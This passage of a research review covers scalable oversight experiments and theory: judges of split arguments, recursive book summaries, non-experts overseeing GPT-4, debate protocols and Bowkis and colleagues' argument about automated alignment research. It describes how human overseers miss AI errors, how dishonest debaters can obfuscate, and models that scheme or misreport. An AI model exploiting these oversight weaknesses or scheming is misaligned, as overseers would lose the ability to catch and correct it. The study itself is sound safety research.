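The result also depended heavily on how the researchers combined the judges' estimates. For the last row, the best rule was in effect to let the most sceptical judge decide. When they instead required the median estimate to be above 75%, accuracy fell to 55%. The judges disagreed widely, but they shared a bias towards belief. For most steps, their average estimate was above 50% even when the claim was false. Averaging doesn't remove this bias, but relying on the most sceptical judge partly corrects it. However, at least one judge will usually doubt a true claim too, which helps explain why 14 of the 24 true claims failed.

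Ought looked at the mistakes made under a more moderate rule. Nine false claims had passed, and in eight cases the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The quotations called the activists "kids" and "brats", which the reviewer had meant as a comment on their maturity. The rest of the review made clear that they were older, but no quotation short enough for the experiment could show this, so even an excellent judge would probably have been misled.

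In another case, the judges missed a gap that a better judge could have noticed with the same information. The claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading, but not that the reviewer was glad because of the politics.

Twelve true claims failed under the same rule. Mistakes by the experts who built the arguments and split them into steps contributed to eight of these failures. The experts were Ought employees who knew the purpose of the study, and the same person usually wrote both the claim and the argument for it. Some judges also saw several steps of one argument, although the researchers tried to avoid this and discarded judgements from people who said it had affected them.

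### Summaries of summaries

OpenAI tried splitting on a much larger scale in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), which trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise novels. A program cut each book into about 200 passages, and the model summarised each one. The program then joined the summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group, repeating this until one summary covered the whole book. People wrote example summaries and chose the better of two summaries by the model. They judged each summary only against the passage or group of summaries it was made from, so they never had to read the book. Training on judgements of whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

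The rating process resembled Christiano's managed process. OpenAI trained the raters and paid them by the hour, and a second rater often reviewed their work and gave them a chance to reply. The instructions also guarded against one systematic error. People tend to prefer longer summaries because they contain more, so raters had to judge how well each summary used its length. Wu and colleagues found that length then had little effect on the quality scores.

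For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and scored model-written ones from 1 to 7. The best model got a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for more than 15%. On average, its summaries were still significantly worse than the human ones. They also scored lower than the model's work on any single level, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors accumulating from one level to the next.

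Wu and colleagues give an example of a mistake that can get past a careful rater. In *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks the heroine for her hand, meaning for a dance. The passage alone doesn't make this clear, and the model summarised it as a proposal of marriage. A rater one level up compares the next summary only with the summaries from the level below, so a rater who follows the instructions should approve a mention of the proposal, and the mistake moves up a level. Wu and colleagues would have liked raters to be able to check the original, but their models couldn't take in enough text at once, and the change would have made the raters' work harder.

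Some information gets lost without anyone making a mistake. If a character's resentment builds through dozens of small details, each may be too minor to include in its chapter's summary, and then the person summarizing the whole book never learns about a main theme. More accurate raters wouldn't help, because each chapter summary is fine.

Splitting the task made the feedback practical to collect. Wu and colleagues never trained a model on the judgements of people who had read the book, so the experiment doesn't show whether the split feedback was more reliable than those judgements.

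In later work at Ought, language models did the small steps. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, looked for the step where a chain of model calls went wrong, improved that step or split it further, and tried again. This raised accuracy from 25% to 65% on describing the placebo used in a medical trial, and from 38% to 69% on questions about research papers. The developers could tell which ways of splitting worked because they had the correct answers, which H would not have for an open question.

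### Non-experts and a model that knows more

Film reviews and novels are easy enough to check by reading them. For harder subjects, researchers can use the sandwiching experiments that Cotra proposed, in which non-experts work with a model that knows more than they do. Participants can split the question into smaller ones or use any other method the researchers allow. The researchers then score the results against withheld expert answers. Wentworth expected such pairs of non-expert and model to do about as badly as his business owner and lawyer.

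Bowman and colleagues ran a simple version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight* (2022). Participants talked to a language model about exam-style questions on many subjects, and about long stories they had only five minutes to look at. People with the model did better on both tasks than people alone or the model alone. Participants reported two small-scale ways of splitting a judgement: asking for specific facts before asking for an answer, and putting each option to the model as a separate true-or-false question.

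This was one of the most hopeful results in the field, so it matters why the participants did well. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, obtained the transcripts and found that on the exam questions, participants who questioned the model more tended to give worse answers. Participants who answered correctly had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Participants who sent no messages did best. The same pattern appeared when Bowman's team repeated the experiment with a stronger model.

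Recchia and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation for much of the success: participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. Suppose somebody knows 30% of the answers on a test with four options per question, and the model gets 70% right, whether or not the person knows the answer. Guessing the rest, the person scores about 48% alone. By answering what they know and copying the model otherwise, they score

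$$0.3+0.7\times 0.7=79\%.$$

This strategy scores higher than either the person or the model alone, even though the person hasn't found any mistakes by questioning the model. If a later model knows everything the person knows, the strategy scores the same as the model alone.

The transcripts can't prove this explanation. People presumably asked more about questions they found difficult, so the pattern doesn't show that asking made their answers worse. The pattern was also absent for the stories. Participants hadn't had time to read those, so they could seldom have known the answers already, and their success may reflect a real ability to get useful information out of the model. But the explanation fits a review of 106 experiments on people working with AI, which Recchia and colleagues cite. In that review, people and AI together usually did better than the AI alone when the person was the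 stronger partner, and worse when the AI was stronger.

### Questioning a model that is right three times in four

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which the participants' own knowledge would be of little use. They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. When asked directly, GPT-3.5 answered three of each person's four questions correctly. The participants knew that it was usually but not always right, and had instructions based on the questioning techniques from Bowman's study. They typically spent about seven minutes on a question.

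*Confirmation bias* (2025), a longer version of the paper, gives the full results. Participants were right 55% of the time before they talked to the model and 71% afterwards. The model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better by always accepting its answers. In the cases where its direct answer was wrong, only 72 of the 192 participants ended up right, whereas tossing a coin would have given about 96. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had changed its answer during the conversation. In another 40, the participant noticed contradictions in its replies or pieced the answer together from several of them. Those 40 cases show real oversight, but it would work less well on a model whose mistakes were consistent.

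Half the participants first read arguments by the model for both possible answers. They scored 73%, against 69% for the others, but the difference wasn't significant. They did clearly better when the model's direct answer was wrong, though the researchers hadn't planned to analyse those cases separately, so this finding needs to be replicated. Some participants also knew that they could earn a £6 bonus if an AI that imitated their questioning became much more accurate, but this made no difference to how well they did.

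### Twenty minutes of research

The main experiment addressed two fair objections, that these people were in a hurry and that they couldn't look anything up. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who had all completed a trial version, and paid them $17.50 per question for 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, a participant gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave a second estimate. They then researched the question online for about twenty minutes and gave a final estimate. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time, and the participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

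Half of them also received six smaller questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check whether its answer was correct. For a choice between two Lojban translations that differed in one word, the list began with questions about the exact meanings of the two words. This resembles a late stage of iterated amplification, when the model proposes the subquestions and people answer them.

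The smaller questions didn't help. Participants who were given them were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two groups did about 1,700 hours of research between them, assuming everyone took the suggested twenty minutes. They were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer from GPT-4.

Part of the explanation is that GPT-4 chose the questions used to check its own work. Experts reviewed the twelve cases where it had been wrong and judged that, on average, only 39% of its questions would steer a non-expert towards the right answer. Among the questions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%. Every list contained at least one useful question, but the participants didn't know which questions were useful.

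After their research, participants in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose more when it was right, so the research had some value. But many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. One wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes.

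Some increase in confidence would be reasonable, though. Suppose that a participant starts out 75% sure of GPT-4's answer, that research never casts doubt on a correct answer, and that it exposes a wrong one with probability $d$. After finding nothing wrong, the participant should be sure to the degree

$$\frac{0.75}{0.75+0.25\,(1-d)}.$$

If research exposes half of all wrong answers, an answer that survives it has an 86% chance of being right. If research exposes only a tenth, the chance is 77%. A careful person who finds no problem with a wrong answer will therefore become slightly more confident in it. The mistake is forgetting how easily the research could have missed the problem. The experiment can't fully separate this mistake from confirmation bias, because everyone in the two main groups saw GPT-4's answer before starting their research.

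Whatever the cause, the errors seem to have been largely systematic. If each participant in the group without the smaller questions had independently had a 74% chance of answering each question correctly, their scores would have had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, but the actual figure was 4. Scores cluster like this when people tend to get the same questions wrong, and a majority vote would have removed few of those errors.

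Recchia and colleagues warn that their results provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general. They tested two simple methods on questions with two possible answers, and their participants weren't experts, who might have been much harder to sway. Still, when the paper appeared in March 2026, they knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method had beaten a simple baseline in which a leading model picks an answer and argues for it.

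Even a success might be hard to interpret. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out that most oversight studies record whether a judge reaches the right verdict, but not whether the judge found the actual flaw. A judge who rejects a bad answer about surgery because of its tone is scored as correct, but may accept the next bad answer because it sounds better. Recchia and colleagues have published sets of flawed solutions in which experts have identified the errors, so that future experiments can check judges' reasons as well as their verdicts.

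### Which results are about the raters

Ought's study of arguments and the experiments by Recchia and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about rater quality, because fallible people made the judgements and the researchers could compare them with known answers. In both, people shared a tendency to believe what they were shown. The 2018 puzzles and Ought's later work with language models provide evidence only about whether a task can be split. The relay and the book summaries used people, but their failures reveal more about splitting than about the raters, since the worst problems came from what each person couldn't see.

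None of these experiments gave the same small questions to two groups of raters chosen to differ in skill. The closest evidence comes from comparing people within Recchia's groups. In the first experiment, people who were better with numbers did slightly better, but the link disappeared in most of the more detailed analyses. In the second, experience in medicine, law or invented languages made no significant difference. The pay and instructions may have mattered more. Among the first 67 freelancers, those given GPT-4's smaller questions did slightly but significantly worse than those without them. For the remaining 39, Recchia and colleagues rewrote the instructions and added $15 for each correct answer, and the difference disappeared.

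## Oversight methods designed to tolerate wrong human answers

The freelancers Recchia and colleagues hired had time, decent pay and internet access, but they still tended to get the same questions wrong. If developers can't remove errors like these, they need an oversight method that reaches the right answer despite them. Majority voting and reliability amplification do this for random errors. Several groups have tried to do the same for systematic errors, mostly by changing how much depends on each answer or estimating which answers to distrust.

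### A critic who may overrule the raters

Much of this work concerns debate, in which two AI systems argue about whether a claim is correct and a human judges who won. Each debater can pick out one weak point in the other's case, so the human only has to judge that point.

Debate and iterated amplification can both be seen as short cuts through a much larger computation, M, which is usually a tree. M puts the smallest questions to people, H, at its leaves. People don't always give the same answer twice, so formally

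$$H: X \to \Delta Y,$$

where $X$ is the set of questions, $Y$ is the set of answers, and $\Delta Y$ is the set of probability distributions over answers. $M(H)$ is what the whole tree would conclude if somebody could afford to run it. Safety then depends on whether $M(H)$ is safe, and on whether training produces an AI that answers as $M(H)$ would.

Geoffrey Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposed a way to make $M(H)$ safer. Irving, then at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), expected developers to start with a computation that would be safe if people made no errors, or only random ones, but isn't safe with real people. He suggested assuming that H is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions drawn from some distribution $\mu$. Nobody has to know which questions those are. The debate then gets an extra rule (its two AI debaters are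 called Alice and Bob, like Saunders's researcher and crowd worker, but have nothing to do with them):

1. Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it.
2. Bob chooses a rule $R$ that marks some questions as unreliable. It may mark at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them, so $\Pr_{x\sim\mu}(R(x)=1)\le\varepsilon$.
3. Whenever the debate needs a person's answer to a marked question, Bob can replace that answer with any other.
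4. Alice wins if the claim still stands.

If Alice's case relies on questions that humans answered wrongly, Bob can mark exactly those questions and supply the right answers. But Bob can also replace right answers with wrong ones. Irving concluded that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive any $\varepsilon$-fraction of errors.

Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 clinics have a low complication rate for eye surgery, and raters check each clinic's records to answer whether its rate is low. These 99 questions are among 1,000 equally likely questions in $\mu$, and $\varepsilon$ is 1%, so Bob can rewrite ten answers. If the raters answer yes for 66 clinics, Bob can reduce that to 56, which is still a majority, and Alice wins. If they answer yes for 55, Bob can reduce that to 45, and Alice loses even if her claim is true. Alice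 does even worse with an argument whose ten steps must all hold, or with the thousand-leaf tree in which one wrong leaf is fatal, because Bob needs to rewrite only one answer.

The raters' mistakes also reduce Alice's margin. If the surgery is low-risk at 66 clinics but raters wrongly answer no for ten of them, Alice starts with 56 and loses. So the rule makes it harder to win with a false claim, but it also causes some true claims to fail even when a clear majority of cases supports them.

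### Which questions count

Irving called his own protocol misleading as stated, because it doesn't specify the question distribution $\mu$. It could cover the questions that people normally answer or the questions that trained debaters ask them, and these may have little in common. Debaters might learn to ask strange questions, most of which fall within the 1% of ordinary questions that people get wrong, so a low error rate on ordinary questions doesn't make the debate safe. Developers can run the debaters to find out what they ask, but would still have to assume that people answer those questions well.

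In the comments, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure $\varepsilon$ when many of the questions have no known correct answers. He also worried that Bob could target the few answers that matter. His analogy was an oracle that can tell whether any given computer program will ever stop. If Alice and Bob are debating one program, only a tiny fraction of the oracle's answers are relevant, so Bob can rewrite all the relevant ones. The same problem arises in the clinic example if $\mu$ contains a million questions instead of 1,000. Bob can then rewrite 10,000 answers, including all 99 about the clinics, and Alice loses however good the evidence is.

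Irving replied only to the question about measurement. He said that in some cases a larger and more expert team with more time could give better answers, and developers could compare ordinary raters with that team, provided they knew $\mu$. Otherwise they could raise $\varepsilon$ until the system stopped making useful progress, then lower it slightly. He admitted that this option "isn't amazing". It bases $\varepsilon$ on the system's progress, so $\varepsilon$ may be lower than the raters' real error rate. Comparing raters with the expert team would give a better estimate, but it would miss mistakes that the experts also make.

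Dai's other objection seems harder to answer. One possible fix is to count only the questions that could come up in a given debate. For the clinics, 1% of 99 questions is less than one, so Bob couldn't rewrite anything. But people would then have to be right about at least 99% of the questions on every topic, instead of 99% overall. That is a much stronger assumption, because systematic errors tend to cluster on particular kinds of question.

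Even if everyone agreed on $\mu$, Bob couldn't write down $R$, which has to cover every possible question. Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, once the question for debate is known. To find out whether Bob has marked a question, the developers ask Cliff, then restore the saved copy so that one question can't affect the next. They also try Cliff on a random sample from $\mu$ to check that it doesn't reject too many answers. Alice and Bob both start from the saved state, so each can predict what Cliff will reject.

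This makes $R$ consistent, but Cliff has to work out in advance which answers will matter. Irving considered building Cliff gradually as the debate goes down the tree. He didn't see how to do it, because the same question may come up in different branches, which makes it hard to divide Bob's allowance between them.

### Rejecting fragile arguments

Other work on debate also requires arguments that don't depend on a few answers, but for a different reason. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into pieces so difficult that nobody can find the flaw, even when both debaters know there is one. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) address these obfuscated arguments by having one debater, the estimator, assign a probability to each subclaim made by the other, the prover. The prover must then identify a wrong estimate. If neither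 debater can find a problem, the estimator wins.

In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice has written a large change to a computer program. Bob can't find a bug but suspects that some parts contain one, so he gives those parts a low probability of being correct. To win, Alice needs enough tests that the change as a whole is probably correct even if Bob doubts any single test. Correct arguments that depend on very precise probabilities will lose. The researchers accept this because they think people should distrust any argument that depends delicately on combining many vague judgements.

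*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the debate rules. Alice divides a claim into subclaims and states which are true. Bob can win at once by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors in the subclaims. Otherwise, he picks one subclaim and the debate continues on it.

Their example is a research assumption that counts as justified if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers do. If the assumption isn't justified, at least a sixth of all the papers must be ones that Alice has described wrongly. Bob can pick one of the supposedly supportive papers at random and will find a false description with probability

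$$\frac{1/6}{2/3}=\frac14.$$

If Alice says that only 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, one false description could change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. The rules let Bob reject this argument as too fragile.

Li and colleagues measure fragility with $\rho$, which is 4 in the first case. If every step has fragility at most $\rho$ and there are $d$ levels, one debate exposes a false claim with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. With three levels and 99 subclaims at each step, the full tree has 970,299 leaves. If $\rho$ is 4, a single debate exposes a false claim at least one time in 64, so about 190 debates are enough to catch it with 95% probability.

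However, the proof treats a person's answer at a leaf as correct by definition. If raters consistently misjudge the kind of paper that Bob selects, the debate will reliably reach the wrong conclusion. The requirement guards against mistakes that Alice hides among many correct subclaims, but not against mistakes by the judges, which Irving's extra rule addresses.

Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better if it can only ask people questions and see their answers. Doing better might require something like reading the code that human judgement runs on, which they consider implausible. Fragile arguments will therefore still take a lot of work to check, even if some are true and important.

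The method in *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) needs only one AI, which carries out a computation that depends on many human answers and then has to prove the result. If changing up to 1% of the answers would not change the result, it is enough to show that the AI has misreported no more than 1% of them. Checking 300 answers at random gives a 95% chance of exposing an AI that has misreported more than that. To make fragile tasks more robust, Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer from several people. Rephrasing should help with the sensitivity to wording that Ghafouri and colleagues found, but neither remedy does much about mistakes that people make regardless of the wording.

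These guarantees are still mostly theoretical. AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* calls for tests of prover-estimator debate with human participants and notes that nobody has yet tried it in practice. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production.

### Estimating which ratings to trust

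Roger Dearnaley, another reader of Irving's proposal, thought it needed a much more detailed theory of human error. A single $\varepsilon$ does not distinguish the slips of tired raters from the mistakes of manipulated raters, which may all be in the same direction.

Some researchers have built simple theories of this kind into RLHF. The usual model says that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

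$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(r_1-r_2)}},$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards that the answers deserve and $\beta$ is how reliably the person picks the better one. If one answer deserves two points more than the other, people choose it 88% of the time when $\beta$ is 1, but only 55% of the time when $\beta$ is 0.1. A low $\beta$ therefore tells the reward model to learn little from a choice.

Developers normally use the same $\beta$ for every comparison. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposed adjusting the model according to how well a rater's choice should reflect the rater's actual values, given what the rater knows and can judge. In a setting where ratings were likely to be unreliable, this produced reward models that put more weight on factual accuracy.

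Horter and colleagues set $\beta$ separately for each choice, using

$$\beta=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta-D)}}.$$

Here $D$ is a language model's estimate of the probability that the choice reflects a cognitive bias, $\theta$ is the level at which the method starts to reduce a choice's weight, and $k$ controls how sharply the weight falls. The weight depends on the answer the rater chose, not just on whether the question tends to trigger a bias. In a well-known example, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about discrimination. Most think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which is impossible. A rater who avoids this mistake keeps full weight.

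Tests of the method used questions with known answers and simulated raters who gave the biased answer three times out of four. A model trained in the usual way on these ratings gave the right answer less than 2% of the time, compared with 42% before training. With the adjusted $\beta$, it was right 68% of the time. When five out of six ratings were biased, it was still right 54% of the time.

The improvement depended heavily on whether the language model could recognise the bias. The method beat ordinary training by over 80 percentage points on the 21 kinds of bias that the model identified with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point on the four where the model did little better than guessing. Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the model where its answers were consistently backwards, so the method relied on someone knowing some of the right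 answers.

Lowering $\beta$ to zero removes a choice's influence on the reward model but can't reverse the choice. In the experiment, the reward model could still learn from the quarter of ratings that were correct. If every rater made the same mistake, removing the biased ratings would leave no ratings to learn from.

A wrong rating can still be informative if the AI has an accurate model of what the rater believed. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) uses the example of a robot hand that moves in front of a ball. From the rater's viewpoint, the hand seems to have grasped the ball, so the rater gives positive feedback. An AI that assumes the rater saw correctly learns to put the hand in front of the ball, while one that accounts for the rater's mistaken belief can infer that the rater wants the ball grasped.

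But someone who just liked the hand to be there would give the same feedback. The paper's mathematical results allow for such ambiguity, which remains even if the model of the rater's beliefs is exactly right. As in the keyboard example, resolving it requires something besides the ratings, and for advanced AI that would have to include knowledge of what people believe about work they don't understand.

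Raters could also say how sure they are. AISI's agenda includes the question of whether developers should give more weight to confident ratings, or to people whose confidence is usually justified. In *TASTE*, experts agreed more often about preferences they held strongly after discussion, which is mildly encouraging. Confidence wouldn't help if an assertive tone had persuaded the rater.

### People and models that make different mistakes

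A developer might not need to know why people get certain questions wrong if another source gets them right. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested whether AI models could be that source. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions with reliable answers, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or a model was lying.

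The most common answer in groups of three people was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. On 12.7% of the questions, the people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which to believe would have been right 78.0% of the time. The mistakes of Sonnet and Google's Gemini overlapped more with each other than people's mistakes did with a model's, so pairing Sonnet with a second model would have been less useful than pairing it with a group of people.

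This suggests judging raters by more than their accuracy. A person who is right 60% of the time but notices what Sonnet misses may be more useful for checking Sonnet than one who is right 70% of the time but makes the same mistakes as Sonnet.

Unfortunately, AI help seemed to make people's mistakes more like the AI's. Shi and colleagues tried two kinds. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, with a short reason for each. In the other, which is closer to amplification, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, suggested answers to those it was confident about, and left the rest to the person.

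| | Sonnet's suggested answers | Gemini's smaller questions |
|---|---|---|
| All questions, without help | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| All questions, with help | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Questions the model got wrong, without help | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Questions the model got wrong, with help | 20.6% | 21.8% |

*How often groups of three people were right, from Shi and colleagues. The lower rows cover only questions on which the same model, answering alone, was wrong.*

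With the smaller questions, people became much worse at correcting the model, which is what oversight needs them for, and better at agreeing with it when it was right. Overall scores rose slightly, so a developer who looked only at those would miss the decline. People often had little left to do. On questions about different cultures, for example, Gemini had already filled in answers to 96% of the smaller questions.

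The comparison is observational, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the change. But the change fits the confirmation bias that Recchia and colleagues suspected. Shi and colleagues think it may work better to show people evidence without the model's verdict, or to ask for their judgement first.

They also did not find a good way to decide whom to believe. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and source of human answers. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the better source alone. Most rules relied on confidence, and neither the model's stated confidence nor agreement among the raters separated right answers from wrong ones very well. The 12.7% is therefore an upper limit on what such methods could gain from human corrections, and so far the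 methods have achieved almost none of that gain.

### Evidence that fails together

All these methods are meant to tolerate wrong answers. But Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that a conclusion can be badly wrong even if every answer is right, because people or models have combined the answers incorrectly.

One plan is to have AI agents do more and more of the research on aligning their successors. Each generation would help assess whether the next one is scheming, meaning that it strategically pursues a hidden objective. Suppose the agents produce ten papers, each with evidence that the next model isn't scheming. Together, the papers are very reassuring if they are independent, but much less so if they all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, because they will all fail if that theory is wrong.

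Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 50% probability that the model is scheming, and each paper is three times as likely to look reassuring if it isn't. Ten independent, reassuring papers reduce the probability of scheming to about 1 in 59,000. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the papers' shared theory is false, in which case they are equally likely to look reassuring whether or not the model is scheming. The probability of scheming is then about 9%, and another hundred papers based on the same theory would hardly change it.

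Better raters at the leaves wouldn't fix this, because each of the ten papers may be correct and report its own uncertainty honestly. Irving's rule allows for related errors, since Bob can mark any small enough set of questions, but a theory behind all ten papers affects far more than 1% of the evidence. Li and colleagues' method starts with an agreed rule for combining subclaims, such as taking the majority. For a safety assessment, working out that rule is the difficult part, because the subclaims are probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers and someone has to know how they depend on each other.

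Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing oversight protocols, including debate, recursive reward modelling and iterated amplification, don't deal with this satisfactorily. They also point out that splitting a safety assessment into parts still leaves some questions that require judgement, such as how relevant an experiment is to the next model. They accept that splitting is still useful if people judge these questions better than the whole, but think nobody knows yet whether people do so in alignment research.

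A defender of HCH could answer that H should ask what the ten papers have in common. That would reveal a shared dataset or technique. It is less likely to reveal an assumption that everyone in the tree takes for granted, and H would still have to estimate how likely the assumption is to be false. Some dependencies are also hard to find because they appear only in groups of three or more papers. These problems are close to Wentworth's complaint that somebody has to notice when work in one branch matters to another.

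Using AI agents to do the research could make matters worse. Agents with the same weights and training are likely to make the same mistakes, and they can produce far more papers than people can compare. Training on human approval favours convincing errors, and the agents' work may also contain errors that no person would think to look for. For instance, an agent testing a model for scheming might give a file a name that reveals the test to the model.

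In most sciences, later experiments would eventually expose such mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that here developers might discover them only after deploying a scheming AI. They worry that even honest research agents and careful reviewers could together produce a convincing assessment that is much too confident.

This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and it is stronger when an assessment has to combine more evidence. A single decisive experiment would avoid the problem, but nobody has found one. Letting an agent choose the few most important papers would make the evidence easier to combine, but reviewers would then have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing whether agents can forecast related events, and using safety engineering methods to map how pieces of evidence depend on each other.

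They also propose that agents periodically condense a large body of research into a few new papers. The agents would score well if a second agent could predict the original conclusions from the new papers alone. Reviewers could then read everything that an assessment relied on. But even if the second agent predicted every conclusion correctly, the new papers could still contain an assumption that all the old papers shared.
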